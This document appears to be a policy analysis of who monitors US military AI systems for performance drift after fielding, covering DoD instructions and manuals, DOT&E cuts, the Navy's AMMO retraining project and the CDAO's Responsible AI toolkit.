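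### Where users' reports go

For much of the Department of Defense's software, these reports go to the program office. The department's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), or Instruction 5000.87, governs a faster route for buying and updating custom software. In March 2025 Hegseth made this the preferred route for developing software in both business and weapon systems, according to the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The instruction was still on the official list in August 2026, with no numbered changes.

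Under the instruction, errors and defects that people find during operations "should be captured in the program's backlogs", which are ranked lists of work for future releases. A complaint that the drone misses trucks in snow would go on that list with requests for new features and security fixes, and the program office and the users' representative would decide its rank. The provision does not require the office to forward the complaint to operational testers or the CDAO.

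The instruction also calls for software to monitor itself while it runs and report on its performance, security and anomalies. For an AI model, this could provide useful records, such as how many objects the drone marks per hour. If that number fell by a third when snow arrived, someone should investigate, because the software can't distinguish between trucks it missed and trucks that had left.

Users have a more formal say through the value assessment. At least once a year after fielding, the sponsor and the users judge whether the software's benefits to the mission are timely and worth the money. The sponsor, who approves the statement of what users need, gives this feedback to the program manager and the official who oversees the program. Both use it to update their plans and decide where to spend money.

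In practice, program offices typically start the assessment and then collect feedback from users, according to *Value Assessment*, official guidance from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains DoD's buyers. A sponsor who wants to take charge of the assessment may do so. The guidance suggests measures including accuracy, the number and seriousness of trouble reports from the field, how many units use the software, and how satisfied they are. The result is an overall rating on a five-step scale from "No Value" to "Exceptional Value".

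A value assessment could detect drift if the program chose to measure accuracy against confirmed targets, but the program isn't required to do so. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, user satisfaction rises from 63% to 72% and the software earns the top rating. The drone could earn the same rating for a better map display even if its recall fell. An annual assessment might also miss a problem caused by snow if it took place in July.

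The results are of little use as an outside check. Programs on this route send data to the under secretary for acquisition twice a year, and DAU's guidance describes the value rating as part of that reporting. Instruction 5000.87 states that the data "will not be used for program oversight". The under secretary's office uses the data to judge how well the acquisition route itself is working.

The sponsor and program manager must write a user agreement before full development begins, and it must commit users' time to giving feedback on fielded software. They could use it to promise that a unit's analysts will search a set number of hours of unmarked footage each month. That would supply the confirmed targets required for a trigger rule, and the unit would have agreed in advance to provide the labor.

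### How the Navy updated its mine-hunting models

The Navy's Expeditionary Missions Program Office (PMS 408) began building tools to track and retrain its models before the 2023 directive and the 2024 manual existed. The office is responsible for work on underwater explosives, including uncrewed vehicles that search for mines. Models in these vehicles classify the objects that the sensors detect.

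The models had a drift problem much like the drone's. The Navy SBIR call for research proposals *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* explains that existing models performed worse in coastal waters because their developers had built them for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In an account by the vendor Latent AI, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a DoD office that brings in commercial technology, gave the Red Sea and Hawaii as an example of how the seabed also varies from place to place. Retraining and updating a model could take up to six months. According to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, the office also had difficulty monitoring models after deployment.

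In May 2022, DIU and the Navy asked companies for tools to fix this, for a project that became known as AMMO. The participants disagree on what the letters stand for. Five companies won prototype agreements that fall, according to ExecutiveBiz: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. Arize and Fiddler sell software that tracks a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Weights & Biases keeps records of training runs, Latent AI shrinks models to fit on small computers, and Domino sells a platform for retraining and deploying models.

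According to Domino Data Lab, the Navy's own developers create and refine the models, while the commercial tools handle deployment, monitoring and governance. PMS 408 therefore kept the people who could interpret a bad result and act on it.

The Navy tried the system at an exercise in the fall of 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. In June 2024, DIU announced that all five companies' tools would move into production. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* later reported that retraining time fell from 12 months to six days, and that the time to get a model onto the vehicles fell from six months to six days.

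These figures come from the project's sponsors and vendors, and they measure how fast the Navy can repair a model. Speed matters because detecting a problem is of little use if the fix takes half a year. But the figures don't measure how often monitoring caught a decline, or how much recall improved on an unfamiliar seabed after retraining. AMMO is good evidence that a program office can shorten repairs, but much weaker evidence that it can detect every decline that needs repair.

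Mine hunting is also easier to monitor than the drone's work in some ways. An underwater vehicle can bring its recordings back for analysis, and in an exercise the Navy can lay dummy mines in known positions, so analysts can measure recall, the share of mines the system finds. A drone crew watching enemy trucks has no record of where all the trucks are to check the system's detections against.

### The program manager's conflict of interest

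A program manager who follows Manual 5000.101 writes the trigger, arranges the monitoring and deals with the consequences of an alarm. These can include paying for labeling and retraining, scheduling another test, and explaining to superiors why an approved system no longer works as well. The manager avoids all of this if no alarm goes off.

The manager can make an alarm less likely without falsifying anything. Lowering the alarm threshold from 84 to 79 out of 100 halves the chance of catching a fall to 80%, and the new threshold still looks reasonable. Checking fewer targets has a similar effect and saves money. Someone who reviewed only the plan's threshold would probably miss both problems.

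It still makes sense for the program office to do the monitoring. It has the test results and controls the contract, so it can get a model fixed. An outside monitor would have to obtain the data, learn the system, and then persuade the program office to act. AMMO's shorter repair times depended on having the developers and the tools in the same effort.

The manual reduces the conflict somewhat by requiring managers to set the criteria before fielding, when they don't yet know which threshold will prove inconvenient. DOT&E also has to approve the test strategy, which contains the monitoring plan, for programs on its oversight list. Other programs lack this central review, and their own components are responsible for making sure they follow the manual. The most useful safeguard would be for someone outside the program to receive the raw counts from each monitoring check, including checks that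 raised no alarm, but the manual doesn't require this.

### Who pays after fielding

Congress gives DoD separate funds for developing, buying and operating equipment, and it can be unclear which of these should pay for retraining a fielded model. Replacing a worn camera is clearly upkeep. But teaching a model to recognize trucks in snow could be upkeep, because it restores the performance users were promised, or development, because it adds a condition the model had never handled.

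Instruction 5000.87 is meant to ease the problem. It directs program managers to treat software development as continuous, without separate phases for acquisition and upkeep, and to plan for work that may draw on several kinds of funds. Each program must also update its cost estimate every year, which gives the manager a regular chance to include labeling and retraining, although the estimate doesn't provide the money for them.

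Manual 5000.101 states as policy that DoD funds operational testing during operations and upkeep, but it doesn't name which budget the money will come from. The policy covers testing, whereas much of the cost of monitoring comes from collecting and labeling data.

AMMO received $16.5 million in April 2025 through a DoD program for speeding up purchases of innovative technology, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The award let Domino and its partners keep developing, deploying and retraining models, and widened the work beyond mines. Most fielded models will need monitoring for years but will never receive such an award, so their program offices will have to pay for it from ordinary budgets.

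### Portfolio acquisition executives

DoD has also changed who supervises program managers. They used to report to program executive officers, each of whom oversaw a group of related programs. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace these officers. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the chain of authority now runs directly from the program manager to this executive, whom Hegseth called the "single accountable official".

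Congress put the new position into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* presents it as a way to speed up decisions by centralizing program management. The services have moved at different speeds. The U.S. Army's *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities* describes six portfolio organizations, each under one leader. According to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the Air Force redesignated all its program executive officers on July 4, 2026, and delegated milestone decision authority in the same memorandum.

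The change makes it clearer whom a commander can hold responsible when a drone is failing. DoD's acquisition strategy promises the executives authority to move money, direct programs and quickly adjust a system's features. An executive with several drone programs could take money from a delayed one and spend it on labeling winter images for another. But the executives still have to work within existing service budgets and legal constraints, according to the defense publication War on the Rocks.

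The same law made the product support manager, the official in charge of keeping a system working after delivery, the program manager's equal. Both now report to the portfolio executive. The change could help monitoring by giving it a senior advocate whose main concern is the fielded system. But Manual 5000.101 still makes the program manager responsible for the maintenance strategy, trigger criteria and data plans. Until DoD updates the manual, the two managers could reasonably disagree about who should pay an analyst to search for missed trucks, and the portfolio executive would have to decide.

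Portfolio executives take on the conflict of interest along with the authority. They are responsible both for delivering new systems on time and under budget and for systems already in use, and retraining an old model may compete for money with fielding a new one. DoD's strategy also calls for less test oversight and a greater willingness to accept risk, but it proposes scorecards with continuous data on how programs and portfolios perform. If those scorecards included the recall of fielded models and the number of confirmed targets used to calculate each figure, an executive would find it harder to overlook a decline.

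## Operational testers and their role after fielding

A program manager who finds that a model has degraded also has to arrange the repair, so an outside check would have to come from people who can measure performance and don't answer to the program. Operational testers fit that description well, but Congress and DoD designed their job around the decision to buy a system, and the testers have much less power once units are using it.

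### What DOT&E can approve and what it can stop

The services run operational tests through their own agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC). DOT&E reviews the test plans, observes some of the testing and writes a separate assessment, which may disagree with the service's. Because the director also reports to Congress, a service has no formal way to withhold a finding it dislikes.

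DOT&E has the most influence before full-rate production. A major weapon program must first complete operational testing under a plan DOT&E has approved, and the office reports the results to Congress. No later decision has to wait for DOT&E in this way. Under Directive 3000.09, the office can call for more tests of an autonomous weapon that has changed, and it can send the Secretary a critical report. It can't order a unit to ground a drone or a program office to retrain a model.

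These powers mostly cover programs on DOT&E's oversight list. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a program qualifies if it is expensive enough to count as a major program, if Congress or DoD leaders take a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical combat capability or significantly changes a weapon. The cost criterion suits ships better than AI, because software that marks trucks in video may be cheap and still determine what every crew notices. DOT&E could still list such software for its importance in combat.

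In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and 87 individual test plans. It rejected one of each because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations. For an AI program, this review lets DOT&E question the trigger rule or sample size in the monitoring plan before the system reaches users. DOT&E also often attached conditions to its approval, and a common reason was that the tests covered too little of the operating environment, including the Arctic and the tropics. Such a condition could have led to the drone being tested in snow before a unit used it there.

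These tests also produce the baseline that monitoring needs, but it is often incomplete. DOT&E had too little data from early fielding and testing to make a full assessment in 10 of the 28 system evaluations it published that year. If a program fields an AI system at that stage, its analysts may have no operational figure to compare with later results.

### When oversight ends

DOT&E may stop overseeing a program as its testing nears completion, which is about when monitoring should begin. In July 2025 it stopped overseeing the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, software that gives commanders planning tools and a shared picture of the battlefield. The office had finished the tests and reports required for deployment decisions, and the last version was about to move into sustainment.

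The same month, DOT&E ended its oversight of a portable chemical weapons detector, saying that development had stabilized and no significant upgrades remained. After an operational test in August 2024, the program office had worked with the vendor to change the detection algorithms to detect agents better and raise fewer false alarms. But the program hadn't finished retesting those changes, and soldiers were not due to try them until the last three months of 2025. The annual report doesn't describe the detector as AI, but its software can fail in the same way as the drone's model, because no alarm sounds when it misses a chemical agent.

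An office that oversees tests has reason to stop overseeing a system when few tests remain, but this makes less sense when the system uses machine learning, because its performance can drift without any upgrade.

### The tester duties in Manual 5000.101

Three provisions of the Department of Defense manual on AI testing give testers work related to fielded systems. Paragraph 3.3.c requires the services' operational test agencies to support the evaluation of changes in how well a system works during operations and sustainment. It lists deliberate model updates and model drift as possible causes. If a program office wanted to know how winter had affected the drone, the test agency could design the comparison, choose the footage and judge whether the lower recall endangered the unit's mission. The paragraph doesn't specify who leads the evaluation or who decides that one is needed.

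Under paragraph 4.3.b(5), test organizations must support the "monitoring and governance" of the fielded system. The examples are automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers can test all of these before fielding. They could feed the drone snowy footage to see whether the alert goes off, then time the switch to the earlier model. Reverting can fail if, for example, the old model expects a camera that the unit has since replaced.

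Paragraph 4.3.b(6) requires the same organizations to "enable timely detection of data drift," though the manual doesn't define "timely." Data drift is a change in the inputs, which may or may not lower performance. A test agency could record the typical brightness, color and contrast of the test images so that software on the drone can compare new images with those values.

Both paragraphs appear under the heading "Test Execution", so a test agency could read them as duties that apply only during a test, such as checking that the alerts work. Paragraph 3.3.c is harder to read that way because it refers to operations and sustainment.

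### Supporting a monitor and being one

To monitor the drone, a test agency would need a steady supply of recordings from the units using it, people to label them, a schedule, and an official to receive the results. The manual doesn't guarantee any of these. It requires the program manager to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which show how the developer built the model but not what the drone has recorded recently in the field. A test agency may therefore learn of a decline in performance only when the program office asks for a new test, after someone else has noticed the problem.

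The manual requires testers to reserve an independent set of test data, which they don't share with the developer. The program's test strategy must describe how this set will stay up to date. Testers can use the set to help determine whether a problem comes from the model or from its surroundings.

Suppose the reserved footage contains 1,000 vehicles, and the approved version of the drone's model found 900 of them. Crews start complaining after an update, so testers run the new version on the same footage, and it finds 870. The old version found 50 vehicles that the new one missed, and the new one found 20 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 70 vehicles would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The testers can conclude that the update made the model worse on this footage,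 and that reverting should help. If the new version had also found about 900, they would look for the cause of the complaints in the weather, the camera or how crews were flying.

This comparison needs no new data from the field, so a test agency could run it after every update. It has two weaknesses. If the reserved footage contains no snow, the model will keep scoring 90% on it all winter, even if it performs worse in snow. If the developer learns the score each time, it can tune the model to do well on that particular footage. Fresh recordings from the units would solve both problems, so the testers still need operational data.

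Making testers the monitors would also have drawbacks. Labeling footage every month would take staff away from testing new systems. Testers who design an alert and later judge the system partly by that alert would be grading their own work. They could avoid this by leaving the monthly checks to the program office and relabeling a random sample of its footage, much as an auditor checks some of a company's invoices.

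### The missing data standard

It isn't clear whether DOT&E has issued the standards for data collection and monitoring that Directive 3000.09 assigns to it. Such a standard could set the minimum number of confirmed targets in a check, or require programs to report checks that raised no alarm. Manual 5000.101 cites the directive as one of its authorities but doesn't contain a standard of this kind. Its paragraph on DOT&E's responsibilities lists only one task, reviewing and approving exceptions to the manual for programs on the oversight list. The office's list of major products for fiscal year 2025 doesn't include a data standard either.

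DOT&E said in its annual report that it planned to overhaul test policy and manuals with other DoD offices, and to use data from sustainment and from the first operational use of new software. The office also planned to work with companies to embed diagnostics in software so that problems show up early.

DOT&E already recommends collecting some data during sustainment to track changes in a system's suitability (which includes reliability and safety) and its resistance to cyberattack. The recommendation leaves out effectiveness, which would cover a drone's failure to find trucks.

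### The 2025 cuts

In a memo dated May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The memo also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* put the previous workforce at 94. Auditors later counted 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The cut was about half of the workforce by Defense One's figure, or about three quarters of the authorized civilian positions by the auditors' count.

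Hegseth estimated that the change would save $300 million a year and said it would get weapons to troops faster. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made the office less agile and efficient. DOT&E's assignment to set standards for monitoring is in a DoD directive rather than a statute, so an order to eliminate non-statutory work could easily cover it, even though the directive remains in force.

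Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that DoD would have to rely on biased sources inside and outside the services. One former Trump administration official doubted that so few people could carry out all the tasks the law requires.

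A former senior defense official quoted by Defense One disagreed about the danger and thought less-safe equipment was unlikely, because the services do the testing themselves and have strong organizations for it. The official said a change in testing standards would be more concerning, but the memo didn't appear to make one.

That argument works best for a test that a service has already planned and funded. It is weaker for monitoring, because the services' testers are not guaranteed field data and DOT&E was supposed to write the standard. Testing standards may also change after all, because DOT&E plans to overhaul its manuals.

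### What GAO found a year later

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. Between January and June 2026, GAO compared staffing records from before and after the memo and interviewed officials in DOT&E and the Deputy Secretary's office. It also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center whose contract Hegseth had ended.

DOT&E's authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 in June 2025 and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. As a rough measure of workload, there were about two programs per position before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and just under four in January if the list stayed the same length. The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise,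 or both.

GAO's summary doesn't discuss AI separately. The change most likely to affect AI was the closure of the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E created new units for cyber and space, but acknowledged in its annual report that the test workforce needs more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI. DOT&E planned to study the gaps left by recent cuts.

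The end of the contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the institute managed the central collection. The disruption mainly put new systems at risk, but monitoring fielded systems depends on the same records. An analyst who sees the drone's recall fall to 80% needs the original test results to know whether it ever did better in similar weather. GAO asked Congress to consider whether DoD needs a repository of its own.

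Programs left the list for several reasons, including finished tests, cancellations, mergers and DOT&E's judgment that it no longer needed to oversee them, so the loss of 92 programs doesn't measure the effect of the staff cuts alone. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted a fall from 251 to 152. Its *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* noted that operational testing of the Army's new rifle was among the items removed. An AI program that leaves the list for any reason also loses DOT&E's review of its monitoring plan.

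Many fast-moving programs were never on DOT&E's oversight list. As of February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for prototyping and fielding systems quickly. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand oversight of such efforts. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid some testing, and GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee it.

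GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it didn't identify a fielded system where this had happened. Much of its evidence came from staff who had lost colleagues and might be expected to object. The staffing figures support their account, though, and the lack of known failures is only slightly reassuring because fewer people may be looking for them.

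Congress has pushed back. In an August 12 letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed to a provision in the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act that requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Appropriators separately told DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not done so as of May 2026.

### The end of public test reports

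On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the identity card that DoD issues to service members, employees and some contractors, to open the reports. DoD said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

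This concern is reasonable, because AI can quickly compare hundreds of program entries from different years. But hiding the old reports does little to address it, because many of the files still opened on August 17 for anyone with the exact address, and POGO has published an archive of them. Restricting future reports would protect more information.

It may also be illegal. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no restrictions on distribution. Another statute requires DoD to post such reports on a public website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer their questions by August 26.

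Program offices and units can still use the reports, so the restriction shouldn't directly impair monitoring inside DoD. It mainly affects outsiders who want to know whether monitoring is possible. The chemical detector's removal from oversight is public knowledge only because DOT&E posted its 2025 report before the restriction. Without the later reports and oversight lists, a journalist would struggle to learn whether a fielded AI system ever had a full operational test.

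### How the services' testers are changing

The Army has moved furthest toward testing that continues after fielding. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026) describes a plan to replace a sequence of separate tests with evaluation throughout a program's life. Gaydon commands ATEC, and Barrett is a senior official in its new Operational Evaluation Command, which combines the Army's former evaluation center and operational test command.

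Under the new approach, evaluators keep a running estimate of how well a system works. They brief early results within seven days of an operational event and publish a full report within 60 days. They once relied on tests run by ATEC, but can now use data from any suitable source, including vendors, laboratories and unit training. ATEC is also building a data network to connect records across locations and classification levels.

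The SGT STOUT, an armored vehicle that defends troops against aircraft, shows how this can work. Four units received early versions in 2022, and in 2024 ATEC sent teams to watch soldiers operate and maintain them during exercises the units had already planned. This gave the testers data from realistic use without staging a separate event. A similar team could check the drone every winter by placing a known number of trucks on a snowy training range and counting how many the model marked.

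But the Army's purpose was to inform a decision on full-rate production. Gaydon and Barrett's other main example, a series of air defense tests, also informs purchase decisions. They don't describe a case in which evaluators kept measuring a system after the Army finished buying it. The methods would suit post-deployment monitoring, but the Army would have to keep paying for them even when no purchase depended on the results.

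The Army's testers are also starting to work more closely with the people whose systems they evaluate. ATEC has placed a test specialist with each of the Army's six portfolio acquisition executives, and the Army says ATEC works in direct support of its Transformation and Training Command. This should give testers earlier access to programs and data. It could also make it harder for them to report unwelcome results, and DOT&E now has fewer people to provide a second opinion.

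In 2026 the Air Force Test Center, which mainly does developmental testing, described an effort to bring its expertise into acquisition, experimentation and operations to influence new capabilities earlier. That should help engineers build recording equipment and alerts into a system from the start, but it doesn't give the center a duty to monitor the system after it is fielded.

DoD's developmental test office had already argued for continuous testing in its 2025 guidebook on AI, where it advised keeping test teams funded after fielding. Those teams could retest the drone's model whenever engineers retrained it on winter images. But the guidebook is advisory, and the office has limited power to enforce it. Under Manual 5000.101, USD(R&E) approves the developmental test strategies of only one category of major programs. For other programs under its oversight, it gives independent advice to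 the official who makes the milestone decisions.

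## The Chief Digital and AI Office and responsible-AI guidance

The CDAO's published checklist for monitoring fielded AI covers more than the testers' manual does. The checklist is voluntary, like most of the office's guidance, and DoD has left most of the posts for this work vacant.

### From principles to a plan

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: DoD's systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance of systems within their defined uses "across their entire life-cycles". The governability principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

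The reliability principle requires more or less testing depending on how DoD defines a system's uses. The drone must be tested in snow if its official use is finding vehicles in Europe all year, but summer tests are enough if its official use is summer surveillance. The ability to switch the model off helps only if someone has noticed the missed trucks, and the principles don't assign that job.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a May 2021 memorandum, which also set six priorities for putting them into practice, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report. One priority, "warfighter trust", includes a testing framework with real-time monitoring, user feedback and "algorithm confidence metrics". These metrics measure a model's confidence in its outputs. They could warn a drone crew that a detection is doubtful, but they are less useful when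 the model fails to detect a truck at all.

A new Responsible AI Working Council, with members from across DoD, turned the priorities into a plan. The Department of Defense (2022) issued it that June as the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. The Pathway contains 64 tasks, called lines of effort, and several concern fielded systems:

- Line 2.2.3 calls for guidance on program offices' responsibilities and authorities for monitoring their AI after fielding, including what to measure. It also covers ways for operators to report changes in performance.
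- Line 2.1.2 directs the CDAO to develop or acquire tools that detect both natural degradation and enemy attacks on AI.
- Line 3.1.1 directs the CDAO to draft standard contract language, including clauses on performance monitoring.
- Line 1.3.2 directs the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy to include "post-deployment monitoring and retraining" in the guidance that components use to plan their resources.

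Line 2.2.3 comes closest to settling who should monitor fielded AI, but it is only an instruction to produce guidance. Guidance that fully carried out that instruction would tell the program office what authority it had and give the drone's crew a way to report missed trucks.

Line 1.3.2 is unusual because it addresses funding. Directive 3000.09 doesn't name anyone to pay for monitoring, but this line would at least make budget planners aware of the cost.

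The tools have to detect both degradation and attacks, but line 2.1.2 mentions notifying testers or operators only about attacks. A tool could therefore detect that snow had changed the drone's images and still not alert the crew.

### The toolkit's monitoring step

The CDAO developed the Responsible AI Toolkit to help carry out the Pathway. In an evaluation of how the office governs AI, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) quoted the CDAO's description of the toolkit as a "voluntary process". The toolkit's checklist, which appears in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, has twelve items on continuous monitoring.

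None of the twelve is binding or names a responsible person. Some overlap with duties in Manual 5000.101 or, for weapons, Directive 3000.09. The right-hand column of the table shows who must carry out those duties.

| Item | What the toolkit calls for | Closest binding duty elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuous testing, support and monitoring, so that the system keeps meeting its performance goals | Program managers must write a monitoring plan; components must provide for monitoring of weapons |
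| 2 | Procedures to monitor and reduce drift, changes in operations, and users' errors, misuse and loss of skill | The same duties, for changes in the environment; components must periodically review weapons training |
| 3 | Confirmation that these procedures can detect and avoid unintended consequences | Senior officials must check for a monitoring regime before approving some autonomous weapons |
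| 4 | Procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways | Test organizations must support shut-off and reversion |
| 5 | Plans for incremental training, which updates a model with new data | Program managers must provide infrastructure for retraining |
| 6 | Continuous monitoring of harms, opportunities and impact, with regular risk assessments | No close counterpart |
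| 7 | Procedures to detect unintended or novel uses | Combatant commanders must prevent unapproved uses of weapons that need senior review |
| 8 | Procedures for rolling out updates, including any risky downtime | Components must test changes to weapons |
| 9 | Continued collection of trust and assurance metrics | No close counterpart |
| 10 | A plan to update assessments after new functions, new training data, drift or other changes | Substantially changed autonomous weapons may need a new senior review |
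| 11 | Attention to new technology that could improve the system or make it risky | No close counterpart |
| 12 | Attention to changes in law, ethics and policy | No close counterpart |

The last three items are questions, such as whether anyone will track changes in the law, so a project team could answer "no" and still complete the item.

Item 2 includes the risk that crews who rely on the drone's boxes for a year will get worse at finding trucks themselves. If the unit then switches the model off because of snow, its analysts may find fewer trucks than they did before they had the model. Measuring the model alone would miss this decline, but a program manager could detect it by having crews search some footage without the model every few months.

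The rest of the step covers retraining, retirement and records. Teams should retrain models often enough "to remain relevant", but the checklist doesn't give an interval. It also calls for a retirement plan with conditions that automatically end a system's use. This is the closest the toolkit comes to a rule for acting on a bad result. For example, the drone's program office could set a condition that retires the model if recall stays below 70% in two consecutive checks. But the office would choose that condition itself, and somebody would still have to do the checks.

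Finally, teams should record near misses in an incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. A gradual fall in recall is less likely to be recorded than an obvious near miss, such as a drone nearly directing fire at a friendly truck, because no single missed truck stands out. Incident reporting could become more formal, since a House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defense authorization act includes a DoD program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

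Keeping the toolkit voluntary has advantages. A small team with a model that sorts maintenance records has little use for all twelve items, and the CDAO can revise a checklist much faster than a DoD instruction. But a program manager with little time or money for monitoring can ignore the checklist, even though that manager's system may need it most.

### Central policy and local execution

CDAO officials call DoD's approach "federated". The CDAO provides policy and guidance, and the components carry it out. The Pathway leaves the components to find the people and resources for their tasks, so a component can be advised to monitor the drone without being given an analyst to do it. GAO notes that DoD's 2023 strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI also lets components proceed according to their own assessments of their maturity.

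The office's charter is Department of Defense Directive 5105.89, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). It puts the CDAO in charge of strategy, guidance and policy for AI assurance, including how DoD applies the ethical principles. The CDAO also develops testing methods and tools. The charter does not expressly list monitoring fielded systems among the CDAO's duties.

An older responsibility may fill part of this gap. The Department of Defense Inspector General's report traces it to the 2019 defense authorization act and the CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. One task the report lists is "mandating the performance of continuous evaluation and adaption of relevant AI capabilities". The CDAO inherited the center's responsibilities, and its charter includes "all associated responsibilities" of DoD's senior official for AI. This gives the office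 a reasonable basis for requiring components to monitor their systems, although it is debatable which systems count as "relevant".

The charter also lets the CDAO impose such a requirement by issuing DoD instructions that assign duties to other officials. The CDAO must first coordinate the text across DoD, and duties for Army, Navy or Air Force officials must go through their service secretaries. The charter doesn't expressly let the CDAO ground a component's drone or order the component's program office to retrain the model. It does delegate the Secretary's authority to the CDAO within the office's assigned responsibilities, but these don't include withdrawing a component's failing system.

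This division of labor makes sense for daily monitoring, which depends on local knowledge. It works less well for pooling small samples from several components that use similar models. The CDAO is an obvious candidate to do that pooling.

The CDAO also provides some AI itself, and in that role it is closer to a program office. It launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD staff access to commercial generative AI. In 2026 the platform reached 1 million users and nearly 40 million prompts, according to the CDAO. Those figures don't show how many answers were right. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the platform.

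### Testing frameworks and shared tools

In May 2024, the CDAO published four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). The framework for models covers drift monitoring, data integrity, bias and resilience. The others cover how people work with a system, how its parts fit together, and how it performs in realistic operations.

A decline in performance in the field can involve any of these subjects. Suppose the drone starts missing trucks after a mechanic installs a new camera. Testing the model on old footage would show nothing wrong, but an integration test could show that the new camera sends images at a different resolution. If the model marks every truck but crews dismiss half the boxes after a week of false alarms, the problem is how people use it. The frameworks cover sensible things for testers to check but don't set a schedule for checking them.

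The office also supports software through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, whose products help teams test models and reproduce the results. Sharing this software can make monitoring cheaper, because a program office doesn't have to pay a company to build another tool for comparing two versions of a model. Collecting new footage and searching it for trucks the model missed still costs money.

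Components can also check their own readiness with CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a short list of questions. One is whether they have "tools and processes in place for continuous monitoring of AI system performance". A component with good software could truthfully answer yes even if it lacked the labeled winter footage needed to check a system's accuracy in winter.

### What the CDAO learns about fielded systems

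CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which DoD uses AI, such as automatic target recognition. The count does not measure how well the AI works in any of them.

The Pathway's reporting tasks mostly cover programs and lessons. For the AI inventory, components report each activity's funding, budget line, and academic or industry partners. At least once a year, their Responsible AI leads also report "exemplary" use cases to the CDAO, with best practices, failure modes and, where appropriate, after-action reports. These reports could include the drone's trouble in snow, but the task doesn't require reporting recall for every fielded model, and a lead looking for good examples might leave the drone out.

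The CDAO therefore appears to receive lists and selected lessons instead of regular performance data. Some components may share more informally. The office can also request information, because its charter lets it obtain the reports it needs. Since January 2026 it has had authority to direct the release of any DoD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. A component that refuses a CDAO data request must justify the refusal to USD(R&E) within seven days.

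With these powers, the CDAO could ask for the drone's monthly counts and enough raw footage to check them. But someone in the office would first have to suspect a problem or choose the drone for a routine check, and would then need time to study the material.

### How clearly DoD defined the office

DoD has repeatedly reorganized its central AI office. It created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 under the Chief Information Officer, with a mandate to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Hicks ordered the center merged with three other data and digital organizations to form the CDAO. The new office reported to the deputy secretary, an arrangement Hicks later said would produce an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

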